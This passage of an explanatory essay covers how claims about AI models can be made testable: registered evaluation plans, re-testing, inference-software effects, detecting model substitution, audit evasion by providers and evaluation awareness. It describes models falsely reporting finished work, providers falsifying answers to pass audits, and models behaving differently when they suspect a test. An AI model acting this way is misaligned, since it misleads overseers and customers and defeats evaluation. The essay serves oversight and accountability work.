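A developer can change a registered plan if it logs every change with its date and reason. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation rules affect rankings, logged 147 amendments to its own plan, kept every negative result, and stopped and reworked four defective launches. Such a log lets readers see which amendments came after the results and discount the conclusions that depend on them. Adding runs until the count looks good also changes the plan, so the developer should register in advance when it will extend the test and by how much.

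### Held-out items and full results

If the developer has seen the tasks, it can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a low rate of overclaiming on T would then be weak evidence about other tasks. The usual protection is for someone other than the developer to keep some items private until the test. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises withholding a large proportion of a test set, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training data. If the model does much better on the published items than on the private ones, it has probably learned the test. In 2026, NIST began a program that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

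Whoever holds the private tasks could swap them after seeing how the model did. To prevent suspicion, the holder can publish a hash of the full task list at registration. The hash reveals nothing useful about the tasks, but anyone who later receives the list can use it to confirm that the list has not changed. Testing a model on the developer's servers also shows the developer the prompts, so the holder needs new tasks to repeat the test.

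When the test is over, the developer should publish every registered result, including any that contradict its claims. It should report how many runs it started, finished and excluded, the reason for each exclusion, and the number of overclaims with its uncertainty. Seven overclaims in 100 runs, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The developer should also report results separately for each kind of task, because an average can hide large differences. Zhao gives the example of a rule for spotting agents that have more access than they need, which scored 0.65 out of 1 overall but ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 depending on where the data came from. Flagging every agent scored 0.60.

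A reader who doubts the count most needs the logs of individual runs. Developers publish such records less often than code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 AI systems for doing research and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. If the logs contain private tasks, the developer can give them to an outside checker.

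A registered entry for the overclaiming test could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Broad statement | "The model reports its work honestly." |
| Claim under test | In at most 5% of runs of task set T, model version V reports finished work that the log shows was not done. |
| Policy | Definition of an overclaim, version 1, with rulings on borderline cases |
| Actions and period | 300 runs, one on each of 300 held-out tasks, within a stated two weeks, with the listed prompts, tools and settings |
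| Records and writers | Final messages (the model); action logs (the testing software, run by an outside tester); grades (two people working separately) |
| Decision rule | 23 or more overclaims: contradicted. 8 or fewer: supported. 9 to 22: undecidable. |
| Missing logs | Count them all as overclaims, then all as honest reports. If the two counts give different verdicts, the claim is undecidable. |
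| Left out | Tasks unlike T, other versions of the model, and other ways of misleading a user |

The entry for missing logs is fair to an honest developer, but a developer that expects its claim to fail could delete a few logs to change the result from "contradicted" to "undecidable". To remove this suspicion, a developer can instead claim that the log confirms the reported work in at least 95% of runs, so that every missing log counts against the claim.

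### What reporting templates require

Several groups have written templates for disclosures. The STREAM standard, proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), comes closest to requiring the information needed to refute a claim. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report can meet each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all.

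A report partly meets the criterion on falsification if it states what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. It fully meets the criterion if it also states whether the developer registered that interpretation of the evidence, either publicly or with a credible third party. In a sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for a fictional model, the developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. Two of these conditions are that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and that attackers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.

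STREAM has two limits as a tool for refuting claims. Read literally, the criterion only requires a developer to say whether it registered its interpretation, so a developer that answers "no" could still get full credit. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws.

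Other templates require less. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a voluntary standard drafted for NIST. Its basic template requires a developer to identify the model but makes the whole evaluation section optional, while a more detailed default template recommends that section. The AAIMES Network proposes a minimum for evaluators to report, including the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

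| What a refutation needs | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Default version by Amironesei and Dunietz | Minimum proposed by the AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Required | Must identify the model; version number recommended if outsiders have access | Required |
| Uncertainty in the score | Required, with the number of runs for full credit | Optional | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations |
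| A result that would have changed the conclusion | Required | No field | Not mentioned |
| Registration in advance | Must say whether it happened, for full credit | No field | Not mentioned |
| Logs of individual runs | Not required | No field | Not mentioned |

The gap in the NIST draft would be easy to fill because its rules let anyone write an extended version with extra fields. An industry group or a regulator could add a required field for the decision rule. *Evaluation Cards* deliberately leaves pre-test commitments to separate registration systems and records only what evaluators are likely to publish. Even so, 96.5% of the results it covers lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

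Developers' own reports have been weakest on falsification. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of the three met most of the criteria in full or in part, but none stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain what combination of results would have changed its verdict. The sample was small, and all three reports predated STREAM. But Mowshowitz's unanswered question about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold in November 2026 shows that the problem persisted.

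Developers can reasonably reply that judging a dangerous capability means weighing many kinds of evidence, and no formula does this well yet. Reed and colleagues accept this and propose that developers register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretation. This is a good compromise for judgments about risk, because if the results appear and the developer still reports no such rise, readers will know that it has changed its mind and can ask why. The same compromise would be too weak for a claim such as "at most 5%", where the evidence is a count and the developer has no good reason to leave the interpretation open.

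### Publish the broad statement beside the narrow one

A critic could object that this precision makes claims easy to satisfy and nearly uninformative. Customers want to know whether they can trust what the model tells them, but the developer gives them a figure for 300 tasks that it may have chosen because they were easy.

OpenAI's report on o3 included an early version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer to each question. Both o3 and the older model o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. Reed and colleagues recount that the test's designers later used a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On this version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The report's figures were accurate, but the easier test did not show the improvement.

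The developer should publish both the broad statement, which nobody can test, and the narrow claim, and say what the narrow claim leaves out. In the worksheet for the email case, Zhao quotes the firm's original sentence at the top and points out that the testable version leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents. A final entry lists what no record could show, such as what the person who approved the email understood.

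For the overclaiming test, the disclosure might read: "We believe that the model reports its work honestly. We tested one part of this, whether it claims to have finished work that it did not do, on 300 programming tasks chosen by an outside group. We did not test whether it plays down problems, gives false reasons for its decisions, or behaves differently in long projects." A customer who uses the model for long projects then knows that the test did not cover them. The disclosure should also describe the worst overclaim, because the 5% limit counts all overclaims equally, and a false report that a backup succeeded can do far more harm than one about spelling corrections.

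Publishing the narrow claim with the broad statement also makes the broad statement easier to challenge. A high rate on T is evidence that the model isn't honest in general, although a low rate doesn't prove that it is. In the registration, the developer can promise to withdraw the broad statement if the test contradicts the narrow claim. It can also let its critics choose some of the tasks, so that the narrow claim isn't too easy to meet.

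## Repeat the developer's measurements

Once a developer has published a claim and its test, others can rerun the test. A similar score shows that the measurement can be repeated. A very different score needs an explanation before anyone calls the claim false, because changing the testing software alone can move a score by 15 percentage points.

### How to run a re-test

An independent tester should:

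1. obtain the version of the model that the developer tested, with the same safeguards;
2. reproduce the evaluation setup, including the prompts, tools, software, sampling settings, number of attempts and grader;
3. decide how large a gap would contradict the published score, and run enough trials to detect a gap of that size;
4. compare the two scores;
5. look for the cause of any gap that exceeds the margin.

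A model's name may not be enough to identify the version. *Evaluation Cards* lists two scores for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. One organization reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in different sizes, so the organizations may have tested different models. Developers can also change a model without changing its name.

If the model is not public, the tester needs the developer's permission, and the developer may ask to review the report. METR (2026), which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, considers it reasonable for a developer to check such a report for trade secrets. METR had only an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for this purpose. A written agreement would be safer, because readers need to know that the developer could not remove an unwelcome result.

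The tester should copy the developer's setup even if another one seems better, because the claim is about that setup. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that third parties run all the evaluations in system cards with a standard method. It also mentions the counterargument that developers train models to work well with particular tools. A standard setup might then understate what a model can do, so a tester with enough time should run both setups and report both scores. If the claim compares two models, the tester has to run both under one setup. Türkoğlu's example is the report on Mistral 7B, for which the company reran every rival model with its own evaluation software.

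The margin has to allow for chance. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, compared its own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with developers' published scores. It used a statistical test at the 5% level, and its scores had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2 to 3 points. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a gap of about 5 points would count as a contradiction. But this test allows for chance in only one of the two scores. If the developer's score has a standard error of the same size, and the two errors are independent, the margin should be about 7 points.

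A tester who has the developer's result for every question can detect smaller gaps. Suppose both parties used the same 500 questions and got different results on 40. Only the developer's run was correct on 28 of these, and only the tester's was correct on the other 12. The scores differ by just 3.2 points, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) recommends publishing scores for individual questions so that others can make this kind of comparison.

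### Chance, setup or a bad claim

A gap between the tester's result and the developer's can come from chance, from a difference in setup, or from a claim that is false or selective. The tester should consider the developer's honesty last, because chance and setup can produce large gaps even when both parties measure carefully and report honestly.

The tester runs more trials to check for chance. This is necessary even with the model's "temperature" set to zero, which turns off the deliberate randomness in its answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges grade the same answers ten times each, at temperature zero and with each judge's version fixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers, the main judge changed its verdict about 5% of the time. The rate was 0.13% for the steadiest judge and nearly 10% for the least steady.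 The main judge's changes mostly averaged out, and it put the same models at the top in all ten runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for each judge, with published intervals.

Running more trials does not remove a gap caused by a difference in setup, because the difference affects every trial. The tester can look for the difference by comparing the developer's transcripts with new ones for the same questions, or by changing one setting at a time and watching the score. Such differences often have innocent causes. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a developer that plans ten trials, loses three to technical faults in the hectic weeks before a launch, and reports results over five.

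A developer's claim is false if its own run records do not produce the published score under the stated rule. Selective reporting, such as publishing only the best of several runs, is harder to catch. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will on average be about 2.3 points above a typical run. One re-test can't reveal so small a bias, but re-tests on many benchmarks can, because without selection about half of the new scores should be above the published ones. At least nine out of ten new scores would be lower by chance only about 1% of the time. A difference in setup could also have lowered them all, so proving selection requires a record of the runs that the developer left out.

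### How much the testing software matters

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) collects 37 cases in which a choice about testing or reporting led to different figures for the same or closely matched work. One case involves MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The model LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with the Berkeley evaluation code and 48.8% with another program, lm-evaluation-harness, even though its weights were identical. The 14.9-point gap came from differences in the programs' prompts and in how they extracted the model's answer from its output.

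Another case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in repairing real software. The systems SWE-agent and Agentless used the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Agentless scored 15.6 points higher. The benchmark's public archive contains what each system submitted, so Masters and colleagues could recount the results without running either system again. SWE-agent had submitted nothing for 50 tasks, and Agentless nothing for 4. The 15.6-point gap counts every missing submission as a failure. When Masters and colleagues counted only the tasks with a submission, the gap fell to 13.3 points.

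The counting rule therefore explains only 2.3 points of the gap. The remaining 13.3 points are too large a difference to be chance on about 500 tasks, so most of them must come from how the two systems used GPT-4o. A claim about "GPT-4o's score on SWE-bench Verified" means little unless it names the system around the model. It should also give the counting rule, since excluding tasks with no submission would raise the score of a system that submits nothing on hard tasks.

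Some choices of rule matter much more. On τ-bench, which tests how well models use tools, changing the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the same archived entries had a pass rate of 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, alternative rules changed the score by only 0.6 points. Masters and colleagues concluded that these effects grow with the complexity of the task, so claims about agents are probably more sensitive to the choice of rule.

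Masters and colleagues also examined 50 widely used code repositories for testing and training models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. They propose publishing each score with a "rollout card", which contains the records of the runs, the rule that turned them into the score, and a list of what that rule ignored. A skeptic can then apply a different rule to the same runs. They acknowledge that a developer could still publish only its favorable runs.

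Inference software, the program that loads a model and generates its answers, can affect the score. Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models in six of these programs, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same and the temperature at zero. The largest spread was 16.6 points, for the small reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on grade-school math problems. It scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular alternative. Each program gave the same score with all twelve random seeds, so a tester who used only one program would have seen no sign of a problem.

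Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added an extra marker to the start of each prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and it penalized the model for repeating words, which interferes with step-by-step reasoning. Removing the marker raised the model's score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Even after the team matched the prompts and settings, differences in rounding and memory management changed some scores by several points. The order of the models still matched the reference program's in 19 of 20 comparisons.

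Inference software can affect safety claims too. One small model's vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 points depending on which program ran it. A developer could truthfully report a low jailbreak rate, and a customer who ran the downloaded model in different software could get a higher one.

In a second study, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences. They attributed about 39% of the variation in scores under default settings to the software itself. The rest came from random sampling and the programs' different default settings. Testers can avoid both by turning off the randomness and matching the settings. The effect also depended on the model, with one of the three hardly changing from program to program.

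Both studies used fairly small models that anyone can run. The developers of large commercial models usually run them on their own servers, where customers can't choose or see the inference software. An outside tester therefore can't rule out that software as the cause of a gap between their results and the developer's, and only the developer can say whether the software has changed since the published test.

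### Why a score without settings is hard to contradict

*Evaluation Cards* lists 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5. Of these, 202 are missing the temperature, the limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) or both. Three organizations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of math problems.

Suppose a developer claims a score of 98% on MATH-500 without giving its settings, and a tester then gets 85%. The developer can reply that the tester used the wrong settings, and the tester has no way to show otherwise. The claim amounts to saying that there are some settings under which the model scores 98%, and Popper considered this kind of existence claim unfalsifiable. If the developer had stated its settings, a score of 85% under those settings could have contradicted the claim.

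Disagreements of this kind are common among results that can be compared. *Evaluation Cards* found 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%, the paper's threshold. But 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party, so most published scores can't be compared with another party's.

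In 180 cases where both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' database entries contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The database may omit settings that appear in an original report, so a tester should look for that report and ask the developer before treating a setting as undisclosed.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

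FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult math problems written by experts for Epoch AI. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI states that OpenAI commissioned its 300 core problems, and acknowledges not having been clear enough about the relationship.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said that o3 could get over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing power on each problem (Candid.Technology, *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*). The next best model had solved 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own results, in which the model solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

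Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap. Even if each party had used only 150 problems, 15 points would be about 3.5 standard errors. Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25 o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025) lists different test settings or a different version of o3 as possible causes, and Candid.Technology considered the 25% most likely an upper limit for a version with more computing power than the public one. The cause was therefore almost certainly a difference in setup.

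Chen had mentioned the computing power, so the statement was not false on the available evidence. But Chen did not specify the amount, and many people took 25% as a forecast of what customers would get. Epoch's result contradicts that forecast, at least under Epoch's settings. Outsiders cannot check the claim about the December version because they never had access to it.

OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by writing: "An internal version of o3 solved 25% of this set of FrontierMath problems, using up to this many tokens and this many attempts per problem. We have not tested the version we will release." Better still, it could have added a score achieved with the computing power customers would get.

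Epoch AI now publishes its own setup in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, including the full prompt, the code, the software available to the model and the limit of one million tokens per problem. Outsiders still can't repeat the whole measurement, because only 12 of the 338 problems are public. In June 2026, Epoch also released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a new score on the corrected set can't be used to check one from 2025.

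### Llama 4 Maverick and LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high rank on the site. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had earned this rank. People who downloaded the public version soon noticed that it used fewer emojis and gave less expressive answers than the experimental one.

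LMArena said in its April 8 statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized "to optimize for human preference." LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for public review, changed its policies and added the public version of Maverick to the site. AiNews reports that the public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

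This claim was selective, because the votes were real but Meta used them to promote a model that people had not voted on. In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had correctly labeled its entry as experimental. However, Meta did not indicate that the result did not apply to the model people could download. One more sentence would have been enough: "This rank belongs to a version tuned for conversation, and LMArena has not yet ranked the version we are releasing."

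The scoring method also affected the experimental model's rank. LMArena's Style Control option tries to separate an answer's content from its presentation. With it on, the model fell from second to fifth place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The votes were the same, so anyone who reports an LMArena rank should also state whether Style Control was on.

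### Re-testing frontier models in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several independent organizations tried but failed to measure it fully. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's safeguards refused some test prompts or passed them to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on the ProgramBench test. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, the version without these safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

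*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a longer version of the same article, explains that some testers attempted a "pure" evaluation of Fable 5 without help from the older model, while others chose a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. The practical score measures what customers will get, but it can't be used to refute a claim about what the model does without its safeguards. Only people with access to that version can settle such a claim.

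The switch between models was also easy to miss, because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. A tester who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8. A system card for such a model should report each score measured with the public safeguards on, and the share of tasks that triggered a refusal or a fallback. Any customer could then check both figures.

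Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI raised some of the scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the changes went mostly in one direction, whereas chance should lower about as many scores as it raises.

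Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. An innocent explanation is also possible, since technical faults usually lower scores and fixing them would raise most of the scores that changed. Readers could tell which explanation is right from a log of every run that gave the reason for each repeat.

Reuel and Hardy also found that Astra's system card did not state the number of items in OpenAI's internal test of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Without that number, nobody can work out how far the result of a repeated test must differ from the published score to contradict it. A difference of three points could easily be chance on 200 items but would be strong evidence against the score on 20,000.

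Re-tests can also support a developer's results. Nexairi reports that an independent researcher matched OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-20b after reconstructing the evaluation setup. The model has open weights, so the researcher could be sure of testing the same model as OpenAI.

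## Confirm that the model under test is the model in use

A researcher can download an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-20b and test it directly, but someone testing a commercial model usually has only an endpoint, a web address that accepts prompts and returns replies, and has to trust that it runs the model the company names. A good test result is weak evidence of what customers will get if the company serves them a different model, if it recognizes testers and gives them special answers, or if the model behaves differently in tests.

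### Compare samples of output

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one unexpected reply doesn't prove that a provider has switched models. A tester can instead collect many replies from two endpoints, or from an endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, and calculate whether they could plausibly share a source. Gao and colleagues named this "model equality testing". Their method, which *DiFR* (2025) summarizes, compares replies character by character and needs nothing but samples of output. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

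MMD² = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2E[s(x, y)]

Here s is the similarity of two replies, x and x′ come from one source, y and y′ come from the other, and E means the average. If the sources are the same, the result is close to zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for a color, and a pair of replies scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match 52% of the time, while two from the endpoint, or one from each source, match 50% of the time. The statistic is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. Chance also produces small positive values, so the tester shuffles the replies between the two samples thousands of times to see how large those values get. With this one prompt, the tester would need nearly 400 replies from each source to detect the difference 80% of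 the time. Longer replies and more prompts provide more evidence.

Zhu and colleagues designed a cheaper test for open-weight models in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For each prompt, the tester takes one reply from the endpoint and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the endpoint's reply among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks reveals a difference. With the same number of queries, the test detected substitution better than two alternatives, including when a provider sends only some queries to a cheaper model. Substitution is hard for any such test to detect when it affects only a small share of replies. If a tenth of the replies come from the substitute, the difference between the samples is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about a hundred times as many replies.

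*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave answers on two benchmarks that differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

Failing the test doesn't prove fraud either, since inference software alone can change a model's output. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the prompts, settings and tester's region before comparing repeated samples. Some identity tests look for characteristic replies, or "fingerprints", but *API-TAIL* (2026) cites research showing a provider can fake these.

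Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can save its replies on the day of an evaluation and compare them with later ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does this using few tokens. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a slight change to the model tends to show in its replies. A prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times higher odds of being one on another if both endpoints served the same model, but only 1.07 times higher odds if they served different models. Such a test can show that a model has changed since its evaluation, but not that the evaluated model was the one in the system card.

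### Version pins, published hashes and secure chips

With version pinning, a customer requests a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the developer can reassign to a different model. This lets a tester and a developer refer to the same version, but it relies on the developer not to change that version. Services do change without notice. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which this happened to the algorithm under study.

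A developer can make a stronger promise by publishing a hash of the model's weights in the system card. An evaluator or a court that later obtains the weights can check whether they match the hash. But the hash doesn't show which weights the developer is using to answer customers' prompts.

The commitment also covers only what the developer included in it. Where safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that block certain requests, two products with identical weights can behave very differently. The commitment should therefore also cover the classifiers, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and any rule for passing requests to another model.

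A zero-knowledge proof is one of two technologies that can connect a hash to a particular reply. It shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the reply. Godinot and colleagues note that such cryptographic methods give strong guarantees but usually need the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of extra computation.

The other technology is hardware attestation. A secure chip hashes the software and weights that a machine has loaded and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. A match shows that this machine loaded the committed system, if the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has broken the chip's security. It doesn't cover the provider's other machines, so customers need an attestation for each session. Evaluators also need one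 for the original test, because the developer could otherwise publish scores from one model and then serve and attest a different one.

### Providers that recognize an audit

A provider that knows which queries come from an auditor can treat them differently. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) states that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer scam ads without Meta having to filter them systematically.

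Most research on defenses concerns classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor compares approval rates for two groups and fails the provider if the gap exceeds a limit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, a provider whose gap is one percentage point over the limit needs to falsify only two answers to pass.

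One defense uses the auditor's prior knowledge. In the version by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor privately collects cases with known correct answers. A provider that falsifies answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor flags any provider whose error rate is above a threshold. The auditor bases the threshold on the best accuracy it can achieve by training models on the same task.

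The cases have to stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a provider knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. They assume that at least one plausible model is fair, because otherwise the auditor could fail the provider without asking it anything.

The defense was tested on census records and photographs of celebrities, with between 100 and 5,000 audit queries. A larger audit eventually left the provider no room to hide unfairness in only one of the four cases shown, detecting smiles. Smiles are easy to detect, so honest models all have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict threshold. On harder tasks, honest models make many errors, so falsified answers are hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. The defense should therefore work best for claims about language models when the answers are known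 and good models rarely get them wrong.

Godinot and colleagues proposed another defense in August 2026, which hides the queries that count. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of cases, and the provider answers all of them and commits to its answers.
2. The auditor draws a random sample and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which ones the auditor took.
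3. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample.

The sample also includes a few "canaries", cases for which the auditor already knows the provider's real answer, perhaps from using the public service as a customer. The auditor catches the provider if it falsifies even one of these answers. If the provider falsifies m of n answers, the chance of catching it with k canaries is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k, where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognize a canary.

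With five canaries and q at 0.8, the provider that falsified two answers in 400 would be caught about 2% of the time. If the auditor instead hides its 400 cases among 2,000, the provider has to allow for an unlucky draw. It must then falsify 220 answers to be 95% sure of passing, according to the formula given by Godinot and colleagues, and the chance of catching it rises to about 37%.

That figure is probably too high, because the formula gives a number of falsified answers that is enough to pass, and fewer might do. The improvement also comes entirely from assuming that the provider wants to be nearly certain of passing. A provider that accepted an even chance could falsify about ten answers, the same proportion as before.

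Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to data on credit card defaults, rearrests and hate speech. Hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. For hate speech, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries. The method also assumes that a regulator can force the provider to take part.

A buyer of a language model could use a simpler version of this idea. The developer answers 2,000 prompts and publishes a hash of all the answers before the buyer chooses 400 to grade. The developer can't improve those 400 answers after learning which they are. The developer could still have used a better model for all 2,000, so the buyer should send some of the same prompts through an ordinary account and compare the replies.

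### What each kind of access reveals

Many models can have almost the same overall accuracy and still disagree about individual cases, so a developer can favor the one that suits it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes which forms of access would expose this. It distinguishes a developer that directly alters a trained model from one that trains many reasonable models and keeps a convenient one. Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

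| The auditor receives | Altered model | Conveniently chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed, because a vague description can cover the change | Missed, because a search among models is normal practice |
| Ability to send queries | Missed, because replies don't reveal altered parameters | Missed, because the model answers consistently |
| Training data and code | Caught, because they lead to the original model | Missed, because they reproduce the chosen model exactly |
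| A plan registered in advance | Caught, for the same reason | Caught, because the model has to come from the registered search |

The table is based on reasoning about what each kind of evidence contains and on the assumption that developers avoid outright lies for fear of penalties. Chou and colleagues experimented with conventional prediction models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay, and found that a developer could reverse almost any individual decision while keeping a standard measure of accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

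Chou and colleagues did not test language models, but language model developers also train several versions and decide which one to evaluate. An auditor could not detect a self-serving choice from the code and data there either, and could rarely afford to repeat the training. It is much cheaper for the developer to register, before training ends, how it will choose the version for its published scores, and to promise to release that version. This commitment would have ruled out promoting Llama 4 Maverick with the rank of an experimental version.

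Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied the narrower problem of detecting answers that a developer has swapped. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and gave a detection program varying amounts of data, computing power and access to the classifiers' internal calculations. Access mattered most, and access to the earliest layers helped more than access to later ones. If the same holds for large models, sending more queries is a poor substitute for examining their internal calculations, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

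### Models that suspect a test

Even if the provider is honest and serves everyone the same model, that model may behave differently when it recognizes or suspects a test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discussed it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

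Considering the possibility doesn't mean that the model believed it or acted on it. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is closer to a measure of influence. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge looked for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives little information about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the published rates of misbehavior are too low or too high.

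A model that recognizes tests could make a false claim look supported. Suppose the earlier claim is that a model falsely reports finished work in at most 5% of runs, but the true rate in ordinary use is 10%. If the model behaved the same way in the test, 300 runs would contradict the claim 93% of the time. Now suppose the model recognizes the test in 96% of runs and overclaims in only 1% of those. Its average rate in the test falls to about 1.4%, and the same decision rule rates the false claim "supported" about 98% of the time. More runs would not help, because every run has the same bias. The 1% is invented, and experiments are needed to find out how far real models are from it.

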